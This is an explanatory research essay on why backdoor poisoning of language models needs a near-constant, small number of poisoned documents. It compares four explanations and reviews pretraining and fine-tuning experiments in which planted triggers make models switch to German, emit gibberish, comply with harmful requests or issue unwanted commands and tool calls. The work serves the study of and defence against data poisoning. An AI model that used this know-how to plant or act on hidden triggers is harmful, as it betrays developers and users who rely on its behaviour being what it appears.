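# Experiments that could discriminate between explanations for cheap conditional poisoning

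## Poisoning with a trigger, and four explanations of its low cost

In conditional poisoning, someone plants documents in an AI model's training data that pair a particular phrase with a particular behaviour. The trained model behaves normally on almost all inputs but shows the planted behaviour when the phrase appears. Poisoning a language model this way appears to take few documents, a few hundred in the largest experiments so far, and the number hardly grows when the model learns from twenty times as much text. At least four explanations fit that result, and they have different implications for what would make such poisoning harder.

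### How a language model learns, and how a document can poison it

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It learns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the network produces an output for an example, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, called weights, to improve the next attempt. The model's adjustable numbers, most of which are weights, are called its parameters. Over many examples, the network forms internal representations, called features, of recurring patterns. In an image model, the early layers may pick out edges and the later ones faces.

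A language model's training examples are stretches of text, and its task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The first and longest stage of training is called pretraining, and much of its text comes from the public web. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Researchers often describe a training run by its ratio of tokens to parameters. They call a ratio of about 20 "Chinchilla-optimal", after work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 on how best to use a fixed amount of computing. The ratio for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about 21, or about 670 counting only the 49 billion parameters used for any single token, so the ratio needs careful interpretation for models of this design.

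After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. They often check this data by hand, but they cannot do so for the trillions of tokens of web text used for pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or put text on a website that a developer later collects. A poisoned document is a training example that somebody has planted to teach the model a behaviour its developer does not want.

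*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) includes a harmless case that will serve as the standard example. Each poisoned document is ordinary English text with three nonsense words in mock Latin inserted and the passage after them replaced with its German translation. A model that has learned from enough of these documents still continues English text in English, and switches to German only when the three words appear. The three words are the trigger, the switch to German is the backdoor, and the English text around the trigger is the carrier text. The example is useful because it is easy to score without judging how harmful an answer is, and because a more capable model does not get a higher score merely for being more capable.

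The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. A model that had become prone to answering in German regardless of the trigger would also have a high ASR, so Souly and colleagues also tested prompts without the trigger and prompts with a similar-looking but different phrase. The poison budget, written N50, is the number of poisoned documents at which the ASR reaches 50 percent. It allows training runs to be compared by a single number, which is easier than comparing curves.

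### Why clean data ought to drown the poison

Training reduces the model's average error over all its documents. If P poisoned documents sit among C clean ones of similar length, the poison's share of that average is P/(P + C), which is called the poison rate. With twenty times as much clean text, the rate falls to roughly a twentieth. If the strength of the backdoor depends on the poison rate, an attacker who wants the same effect in a corpus twenty times larger has to plant twenty times as many poisoned documents. Under this rate rule, the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. Under the count rule, the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, however much clean text surrounds them.

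In some simple models, a backdoor with a fixed trigger strength does weaken as the poisoned share of the training data falls. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyzed a linear classifier, which sorts inputs into two classes by a weighted sum of their measurements. In their model, a fraction π of the training data is poisoned, and the trigger's strength α is the distance by which it shifts an input. When π is small, the poison tilts the classifier in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test input moves a distance α in that direction, so the total effect is proportional to πα². To hold the success rate steady as π shrinks, α has to grow as π^(−1/2), so a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong.

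However, the argument from averages is incomplete, because a clean document without the three nonsense words gives no direct information about what should follow them. Someone who tallied what follows each phrase separately would find German after those words 250 times out of 250, whether the corpus held a million other documents or a billion. On this view, we should expect the count rule, and the prediction that proportion matters needs explaining.

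But a neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of parameters. Every clean document adjusts some of them, and in a larger corpus many more of those adjustments fall between one poisoned document and the next, so a count rule is surprising. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor (one that produced gibberish, in that series) in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The four explanations are attempts to explain why so much clean training did not remove the backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit neither rule, from fine-tuning experiments in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger.

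The choice between the rules matters a great deal to somebody who can plant a fixed number of web pages. Zhang and colleagues worked mostly with a poison rate of 0.1 percent. In a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, that is 33 billion tokens, or about 20 million documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used (1,680 tokens). The lowest rate at which Zhang and colleagues still found an effect after fine-tuning, 0.001 percent, would be nearly 200,000 documents. If the count rule held at this scale, hundreds of documents would be enough, but nobody has shown that it does. The largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the DeepSeek figure, and they measured success straight after pretraining, which is an easier test than survival through fine-tuning.

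Under a rate rule, a person with 250 poisoned pages becomes less of a threat as training runs grow, but under a count rule the threat doesn't shrink. A larger corpus can even help the attacker, because a developer who collects text from more places will include more that strangers can write to.

Researchers disagree about how realistic the older percentages were. Zhang and colleagues argued that 0.1 percent was achievable, citing an estimate that outsiders could alter 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia. Anthropic, the AI developer that ran the 2025 experiments with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, calls it unrealistic to assume that attackers can control a percentage of a large model's training data. The Wikipedia argument does seem weaker for larger training sets, because Wikipedia does not grow in proportion to them. But Anthropic also cautions that attackers were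 never limited mainly by how many documents they could write, and that getting chosen text into a training set at all is harder.

### Four explanations for two questions

The explanations do not all compete, because they address two different questions: what the network learns when it learns a backdoor, and why the clean data does not prevent or erase that learning.

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
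|---|---|---|
| What does the network learn? | Memorization: a stored exception | A shortcut feature: a general rule keyed to the trigger |
| Why does clean data not prevent it? | Spare capacity: the network has room for both lessons | Low interference: clean training seldom disturbs what the poison taught |

**Memorization.** *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) informally defines an example as memorized if a model gets it right after training on it but would probably have got it wrong had it been left out. Feldman argues that good learning algorithms have to memorize. Real data has a long tail of rare kinds, and an algorithm cannot tell a rare but genuine kind from a fluke when it has seen only one example. It can therefore be accurate on the genuine kinds only by storing the flukes as well. On this account, the network stores poisoned documents as it does other flukes,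 regardless of how much ordinary text is in the training data.

**A shortcut feature.** The term comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. Their example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they usually stand on and misses a cow on a beach. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, applied the idea to poisoning by treating a trigger as one more feature in the data. They pasted hats onto training photographs of cats, after which a hat on a picture of something else pushed the classifier towards "cat". The three Latin-sounding words are an even better cue than grass, because German always follows them in the training data. A network might need only a few hundred examples to learn such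 a reliable rule.

The **spare capacity** explanation is that large networks may have room to learn the poisoned behaviour without displacing what the clean data requires. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe this as "learning two classifiers in one". They measure the room by how many sets of irrelevant inputs a class of models can label arbitrarily while staying correct on normal data. They call this memorization capacity, but it does not show whether a network uses the room for exceptions or for a rule. They also observed, four years before the large experiments, that the poisoned fraction can be vanishingly small as long as the number of poisoned examples is large enough, though they proved this count rule for idealised classifiers that fit their training data without error.

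**Low interference.** Interference is the degree to which training on clean data weakens what the poison taught. The clearest source would be a counterexample, a clean document that contains the exact trigger and continues normally. Near-trigger text, which resembles the trigger without containing it, might interfere too. A nonsense phrase has almost no counterexamples on the web, and the rest of the clean text may not change the relevant parameters. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective (2023)* describes an extreme case in which the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, so a trigger that points in that direction can succeed however faint it is.

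Spare capacity and low interference are easy to confuse, and one of Manoj and Blum's examples illustrates both. Their clean data occupy only some of the dimensions available to a linear classifier, and the trigger lies in the unused ones, where there is spare room and the clean data have no influence. An experimenter would have to change different things to test the two explanations, because capacity depends on the size of the network relative to what it has to learn, whereas interference depends on what the clean text contains. A huge network with a common English phrase as its trigger would have plenty of room and plenty of interference, while a small network with a nonsense phrase would have little of either.

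More than one of the four explanations can be true. A network could learn a shortcut feature and have both spare capacity to store it and little that interferes with it. Even the two answers to the first question are compatible, if the network stores the first few dozen poisoned documents individually and forms a general rule later. Useful experiments therefore measure how much each explanation contributes. One can widen the network with the data fixed, then add near-trigger text with the width fixed, and measure how far N50 moves each time. If widening the network lowers N50 by a tenth and adding the text triples it, capacity plays some part and interference a much larger one, at least over the ranges tried.

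### What makes an experiment discriminating

An experiment can discriminate between two explanations only if they predict different outcomes for it, and researchers have to write those predictions down before running it. All four explanations can account for the near-constant count, so repeating that result on a bigger model would be informative about risk but would reveal little about the cause.

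Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could be using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. All three rules give correct answers on any test image made the same way, so even a million such images would not show which rule the network uses. When the stars are moved to the moons' corners, the position rule gives a different answer from the other two, and this test showed that the network was using position.

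The German backdoor needs the same kind of test. On triggered prompts that resemble the poisoned documents, memorization and a shortcut feature would both produce German. But suppose the text around the trigger in those documents was all legal prose, and the tester puts the three words into a recipe. A memorized exception tied to legal prose should then switch the model to German less often, while a general rule keyed to the trigger should switch it about as often as before.

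The predictions have to come before the experiments because all four explanations are loose enough to be made to fit a result after the fact. If wider networks need fewer poisoned documents, a supporter of the spare-capacity explanation will take that as confirmation, but a supporter of the shortcut-feature explanation can reply that wider networks learn features more readily. Each side needs to predict the direction of the effect, and preferably its size, in advance.

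It also helps to vary model size and the amount of clean data separately. In their main series, Souly and colleagues increased both together, at 20 tokens per parameter. They note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, while the extra clean text could dilute the poison. If the number of poisoned examples needed stays level as both increase, size and dilution may each matter little, or their effects may cancel out.

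## What has been measured so far

The largest set of measurements comes from 72 language models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest size to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination with three random seeds, which determine a model's initial weights and other chance elements of training.

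The planted behaviour was producing gibberish after the trigger. To measure it, the team had each model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and it is very high for random tokens. The team counted an average rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. The main series therefore shows only whether a given number of documents pushed the average rise above 50. It doesn't give N50 directly, because this measure isn't an attack success rate.

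At every size, 250 documents raised the average by more than 200 by the end of training, while 100 documents never produced a working backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training tokens at 600 million parameters and 0.00016 percent at 13 billion. These results contradict a strict rate rule. If more than 100 documents are necessary at the smallest size, the rule implies that more than 2,000 are necessary at the largest, but 250 were enough.

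Souly and colleagues tested the German backdoor separately on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate states. They resumed training from the halfway point and varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent over 300 training steps. At 1,024 documents per step, a run at the highest rate reaches its 300th poisoned document after about six steps, and a run at the lowest rate only near the end. Success rates were still similar after equal numbers of poisoned documents. But 300 steps cover only about 600 million tokens, so the experiment tests strong dilution only over a short stretch of training.

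The result concerns behaviour tied to a trigger. For general damage, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the drop in quality on clean text follows a power law in the poison rate.

### How much growth the pretraining series leaves room for

"Near-constant" is a loose description, and we can ask how loose. Suppose the budget grows as the amount of training data raised to some power *a*. The count rule is then *a* = 0 and the rate rule is *a* = 1. In every configuration the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. At worst it sits just above 100 for the smallest model and just below 250 for the largest, a rise of 2.5 times while the data grew 21.7 times. That gives

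*a* = ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.30.

So the grid of successes and failures rules out the rate rule but is consistent with a budget that grows roughly as the cube root of the data. (This exponent and the ones below are calculations from the published results; Souly and colleagues don't report them.) From 260 billion tokens to the 33 trillion used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the budget would grow by a factor of about four with an exponent of 0.30, compared with 127 under the rate rule.

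The learning curves are more informative than the final scores because they show when during training each backdoor began to work. Anthropic's published descriptions of the curves let readers estimate how many poisoned documents each model had seen by then.

| Model size | Clean tokens | Poisoned documents seen at take-off, 500 in total | Poisoned documents seen at take-off, 250 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
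| 600M | 12 billion | 100–125 | about 190 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 100–125 | about 110 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 100–125 | 140–150 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 100–125 | 140–150 |

With 500 poisoned documents in the data, attack success rose sharply in all four model sizes after 20 to 25 percent of training, when the models had seen about 100 to 125 of those documents. Even if the smallest model needed 100 and the largest 125, the number needed would scale with model size with an exponent of only 0.07. The runs with 250 documents are less consistent. The 13-billion-parameter model needed fewer documents than the 600-million-parameter model, but a fifth to a third more than the 2-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.11 to 0.15. An exponent near 0.30 therefore looks unlikely for this series, though the data support zero no better than 0.1.

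The curves warrant some caution. The take-off points are rough readings from a chart. Also, the number of documents a model has seen when the backdoor appears mid-run may differ from the number that would suffice over a whole run, because conditions such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) can change during training. In the 600M row, the backdoor took off after 100 to 125 documents at the higher density and after about 190 at half that density. These figures should agree if only the count mattered. Souly and colleagues note that the curves line up better in the larger models.

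A bigger limitation, already noted, is that model size and data grew together. If more data raises the budget with exponent *a* and a larger model lowers it with exponent *c*, the series measures only *a* − *c*, so a flat line is as consistent with both exponents being 0.5 as with both being zero. The runs with half and double data hold model size fixed, and 250 documents worked in those runs while 100 did not. For the 600M model, Anthropic describes a sharp climb at about 150 to 250 documents seen in all three cases. But the data in those runs vary only fourfold, and over that range a threshold between 100 and 250 is compatible with an exponent as high as 0.66. The pretraining results therefore give much weaker support than the headline suggests to the claim that clean data hardly matters at a given model size.

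### Fine-tuning, and two fitted curves

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so it is easier to keep the model fixed and vary the data widely. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with five runs per setting. They ran a similar experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also gave that model a German backdoor. In all three experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. The German backdoor's success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

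The team then searched by computer for short formulas that reproduce the results. For Llama, with *b* poisoned examples among *n* in total, they obtained

ASR = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*b*).

As *b* grows, 0.86^*b* shrinks towards zero, so the power of *n* approaches 1 and the success rate rises towards its maximum of 86 percent. Solving for 80 percent success gives about 30 poisoned examples at *n* = 1,000 and about 34 at *n* = 100,000. N50 is about 17 at the smaller size and 20 at the larger. For any target success rate, increasing *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 adds between three and four examples. Over this range, N50 grows roughly as *n*^0.04, an exponent far too small for the pretraining grid to rule out.

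The printed formula for GPT-3.5 with the German backdoor, ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*), is not reliable enough to use. It gives 80 percent success at about 32 poisoned examples for *n* = 1,000 and 37 for *n* = 100,000, but the same paper reports 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the difference, since a base of 0.94, which rounds to 0.9, would give about 54 and 63.

A third formula, for Pythia, uses *b* instead of *n*: ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^*b*). Here *b* probably counts batches of 1,024 poisoned documents, as in a test where the team fed such batches to the model at different points in pretraining. If *b* counted single documents, two would be enough for 50 percent success. On that reading, N50 is around 2,000 documents, although packing poison densely into batches makes each document less effective.

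Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit as well, and that adding or dropping a few data points can change which one the search selects. Their selection rule also favoured the simplest formula that contained the dataset size, so the slight rise with *n* may partly result from this rule. I would trust the curves as summaries between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, but I would not extrapolate them to trillions of tokens.

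For every poisoned example, the Llama experiment also included one contrast example, a harmful request without the trigger followed by a refusal, so the amount of contrast data always rose with the amount of poison. The hundredfold increase was in ordinary instruction data with little bearing on the planted behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data has little effect on a backdoor, but not what would happen if the contrast data grew while the poison stayed fixed. That could matter a good deal, since Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding contrast data strengthened the backdoor.

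### Fine-tuning replications from 2026

The most informative replication, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), varied the number of poisoned and clean examples independently, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, 161 times. The planted behaviour was an extra, unrequested call to a software tool, and the clean examples were the same kind of conversation without the trigger. They counted a backdoor as installed when the model made the extra call on at least 90 percent of triggered requests.

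No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even where 750 would have been nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with poison rate. This supports the count rule for installation, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, which is too little to reveal slow growth in the number of poisoned examples needed.

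The proportion of poisoned examples affected whether the planted behaviour stayed conditional. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with the behaviour installed showed it on at most 2 percent of untriggered prompts. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An experiment that scores only triggered prompts can therefore miss an effect of proportion.

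Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their seed finished with almost the same training loss (the average error that training reduces), but their success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent. Close to the threshold, N50 therefore partly reflects how many runs succeed. An experimenter who trains one model per setting could easily mistake the effect of a lucky seed for an effect of width or data.

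Other work provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies poisoning that makes a model reveal its training data. It reports that 100 poisoned examples had a similar effect in datasets of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000. But 50 examples often worked about as well as 200, so 100 was probably well above the threshold, and the study could have missed a doubling of the threshold. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the planted behaviour appeared on 55.5 to 64.5 percent of relevant tests whether the poison made up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent of the data. That study also found that the behaviour began abruptly, between 640 and 832 samples.

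*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) comes closest to measuring N50 itself. It concerns LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The backdoor's success rate reached about 50 percent at 19 poisoned examples and exceeded 90 percent at 23. A curve this steep lets an experimenter detect small shifts in N50.

The fine-tuning thresholds range from about 20 examples to nearly 1,000. The studies differ in model, planted behaviour, training settings and definition of success, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the range. No single number of documents applies to every setup, including the 250 found in one experiment.

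### A pretraining study in which scale helped the attacker

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complicated behaviour, again by poisoning pretraining data. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the poisoned data, then fine-tuned them on clean data into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The poison was meant to make the agents issue a particular unwanted command. In the main experiment, every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned, so both the count and the rate of poison were constant across model sizes.

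Their main measure favors the attacker because it counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 sampled responses contains the command. They argue that this is reasonable because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. They also report the share of individual responses that contained the command, which is closer to the ordinary attack success rate. The table gives both measures for the more effective of their two kinds of poison, after all fine-tuning, averaged over three seeds. The two triggers were a string that can occur naturally in the agent's surroundings and a rare string.

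| Model size | Tokens per parameter | Ordinary string: any of 32 | Ordinary string: single response | Rare string: any of 32 | Rare string: single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | about 170 | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | about 60 | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | about 25 | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Success rises with model size on either measure, but the rates differ greatly. Hu and colleagues emphasise a rate of 92.7 percent, which falls to about 51 percent for a single response. In the rare-string results, if the 4B model had had the same independent 1.8 percent chance of producing the command on every try, about 44 percent of prompts would have yielded at least one success in 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5 percent, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts.

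The rise with size fits the suspicion that larger models need less poison, but it is not clear evidence for it. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining the association through later fine-tuning, which is different from learning it more readily. Their scores taken straight after pretraining cannot show which explanation is right, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Results also vary widely between seeds. The three runs of the 1.7B model with the ordinary string ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent.

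A smaller set of runs tests the count rule more directly. In these runs, the researchers scaled the training set in proportion to model size, to 15, 40 or 100 billion tokens, and fixed the number of poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero at all three sizes, even when one success among 32 responses was enough to count. With 50,000 and the rare string, it was 0.6 percent for the 0.6B model, 20.8 percent for the 1.7B model and 0.8 percent for the 4B model. The count rule predicts the same rate at every size, while a simple advantage for larger models predicts a rate that rises with size, and these results fit neither pattern. But each rate comes from a single seed, and results vary so much between seeds that the peak at 1.7B may be noise.

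The failure at 250 documents is compatible with the gibberish result, because the behaviour is harder, it was scored after extensive fine-tuning, and the documents were shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. Anthropic had cautioned that more complex behaviours might not follow the same pattern. For the 4B model with the ordinary string, Hu and colleagues tested nothing between 250 documents, which had no effect, and 0.1 percent, or roughly half a million documents. The number needed could lie anywhere in that 2,000-fold range, so nobody yet knows whether the count rule holds for this behaviour.

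## What the network learns: stored exceptions or a shortcut feature

Counting poisoned documents shows when a backdoor appears, but not whether the network has stored exceptions or learned a shortcut. The difference matters for the count rule because a network's memory of particular passages weakens when more clean text surrounds them, whereas a simple and perfectly reliable shortcut might take a fixed number of examples to learn.

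### Why a good learner stores rare examples

The memorization explanation draws on Feldman's argument about rare kinds of data. He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, divide into species, and each species into close-ups, birds in foliage and birds in the sky. When the subpopulation frequencies have a long tail, a dataset of *n* examples contains many subpopulations with only one example each. Some of these have a true frequency of about 1/*n*, so they will probably appear again, and storing the single example improves accuracy. Others are so rare that storing it doesn't help, but the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases and has to store both.

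Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong).

The factor τ₁ depends on *n* and on how the frequencies are distributed. In his numerical example, the algorithm is trained on 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, and the *k*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*. Each one-off example that the algorithm fails to fit adds at least 0.47/*n* to the expected error. About 17 percent of the examples are one-offs, so an algorithm that fits them badly has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible.

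For a learning algorithm, 250 documents that switch to German are much like one of these small subpopulations. Their frequency is always 250/*n*, so the case for storing them is as strong in a huge corpus as in a small one, which is how memorization could produce the count rule. But the theorem describes what a model must do to be accurate. It doesn't show that training achieves this, and a language model that passes over its data once does not fit every document.

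Feldman also says that a model does not need to memorize a mislabelled example from a well-populated subpopulation, because the other examples show the right answer. Up to the trigger, a poisoned document is ordinary English prose, which is a very well-populated subpopulation. The network therefore needs to store the document as an exception only if it already treats the three-word trigger as setting the document apart from other prose.

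### Verbatim memory at larger scales

Larger models memorize more of their training text. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites early measurements by Carlini and colleagues, who found a log-linear relationship in which each tenfold increase in model size adds about the same amount to the memorization rate. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports nearly the same pattern in newer open models. But the rate varies considerably between model families, and more capable models do not always memorize more.

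Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorize data, even when it has no structure to exploit. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, and larger models memorized them after fewer presentations. Models memorized faster as training went on. When the researchers swapped in a new set of random sequences partway through, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, then memorized some new sequences after a single presentation.

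This supports the memorization explanation, since a large model late in a long training run might need fewer poisoned documents than a small one. However, the models lost the original sequences after the swap, so a model that stores a sequence quickly may not retain it.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how extra clean data affects memorization. The study trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions each time, in up to 256 copies. With the number of copies held fixed, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly all tasks when trained on the larger corpus. So at a fixed model size, verbatim memorization does not depend only on the number of copies. On the 500-billion-token corpus, the larger model memorized more than the smaller one from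 the same number of copies.

The near-constant poison count in the main pretraining series by Souly and colleagues does not rule out memorization, because the effects of corpus size and model size could have cancelled. If the network memorizes the poison, N50 should rise with the amount of clean data when model size is fixed, though perhaps too slowly to show over the fourfold range tested in pretraining.

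### Storing a document and storing a rule

*Mithridates* (2023) distinguishes attacks that only make a model memorize particular training examples from backdoors, which also work on inputs that were not in the training data. Souly and colleagues tested for backdoors in this sense. For the gibberish backdoor, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly drawn tokens. The test prompts were openings of other documents, held back from training, so a model could not pass by recognizing the opening of a poisoned document and completing it from memory.

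The random tokens are further evidence against verbatim storage. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000 carries about 17.6 bits, so the gibberish in one document contains roughly 7,000 to 16,000 bits, and each document had different gibberish. The model that Nguyen and colleagues trained could store 100 bits in one presentation, but only after long training on similar sequences. Wei and colleagues began to see verbatim recall of inserted Wikipedia passages only at 16 copies. A model trained once on each stretch of gibberish almost certainly cannot reproduce it. But it can learn from all 250 documents the general rule that any token may follow the trigger.

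For the German backdoor, the team also kept separate documents for testing, but the scoring counts any switch to German as a success. A model that recited a stored German passage would therefore score as well as one that continued the prompt in German. Checking whether the German stays on the prompt's subject, and how much of it overlaps with the poisoned documents, would distinguish the two cases with little extra work.

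Verbatim storage alone therefore cannot explain the results, but a looser form of memorization could. A network might store an association for each poisoned document and apply it to sufficiently similar prompts. Feldman's theory allows for this because it assumes that a model's prediction for one member of a subpopulation tends to carry over to the others, as it does for a method that copies the answer of the nearest stored example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further, arguing that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of what it has stored.

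The held-out prompts cannot rule out this looser kind of memorization. Every triggered prompt contained the exact trigger, and the text around it came from the same collection as the carrier text in the poisoned documents. Each triggered prompt therefore closely resembled some of the documents that the model might have stored.

### The trigger as an ordinary feature

Besides their experiment with hats, Khaddaj and colleagues support the view that a trigger is an ordinary feature by pointing to natural features that act like triggers. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, tennis balls are so distinctive that adding one to another picture can make a classifier answer "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller images. The team concludes that nobody can detect planted triggers in general without assumptions about the data or the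 attack.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature as a yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing the trigger. Let *g*(*k*) be the average score of a model on an example with the feature, when the training set contained *k* other examples with the feature but not that one. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

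*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

The team assumes that if there are *p* poisoned examples, the trigger is stronger than every other feature that occurs in *p* examples, when strength is measured with some fixed fraction of those examples in the training set. Their reason is that a successful backdoor has a low score without poison and a high score with all of it, so the score must rise steeply somewhere in between. To make the calculation feasible, they also assume that a model's output is approximately a weighted sum over the training examples present. They can then estimate a feature's strength without knowing in advance what the trigger is.

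To check these assumptions, they trained 100,000 image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 in each of eight poisoning setups. They then measured how well the estimated strengths separated poisoned images from clean ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Seven setups scored 97 or more. The other, with 5 percent of the images poisoned, scored 60.9. It contained so much poison that adding or removing some made no difference, so the measured strength was zero. Training on smaller subsets, with less poison in each, raised the score to 99.3. Experiments on language models also cannot measure how strong a trigger is if they use far more poison than necessary.

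The argument makes the shortcut explanation plausible but does not establish it, because a feature in this sense is a property of the input, not something inside the network. A network that stored every poisoned image and compared new images with the stored ones would also score higher as *k* rose. All the subsets within a setup were also the same size, so the experiments do not test the count rule against the rate rule.

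Feldman's formal definition of memorization provides a useful complement. For one training example, it is

P(correct after training on all the data) − P(correct after training on all the data except this example).

This difference measures what a model learns about an example from the example itself, whereas *g*(*k*) measures what it learns from the others. An experimenter could estimate both by fine-tuning many small models on random subsets of the poisoned documents and testing each model on all of them. If models switch to German on a document's carrier text mainly when they were trained on that document, they have stored it. If they switch just as often when they weren't trained on it, they have learned something general from the rest. The total number of poisoned documents has to be near N50, because well above it models would switch whether or not they were trained on the document.

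### How learning a feature makes a trigger cheaper

Seddik and Seddik provide a mathematical account of how training could turn a trigger into a feature. Their clean data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those inputs a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the other class's label. The model is a single "quadratic neuron", and the sign of its output determines the predicted class:

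*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + (β/2)(*u*·*x*)² + *c*.

The term *w*·*x* is the linear classifier discussed earlier, for which the required trigger strength scales as π^(−1/2). The new term is half of β times the square of the input's component along a direction *u*. In lazy training, the internal representation stays as it was at the start, so *u* keeps its random direction. In feature learning, the representation adapts to the data, so *u* turns towards the trigger.

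For a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Without poison, the best value of β is zero, because the squared distance does not help to separate the two clean classes.
2. Poisoned inputs lie unusually far out in the trigger's direction. Training picks up on this by making β negative, with a size proportional to πα².
3. A triggered test input also lies a distance of about α along *u*, so its squared distance is about α². The new term therefore pushes it towards the attacker's class by an amount proportional to πα² × α² = πα⁴.
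4. To keep that push constant as π shrinks, α has to grow as π^(−1/4).

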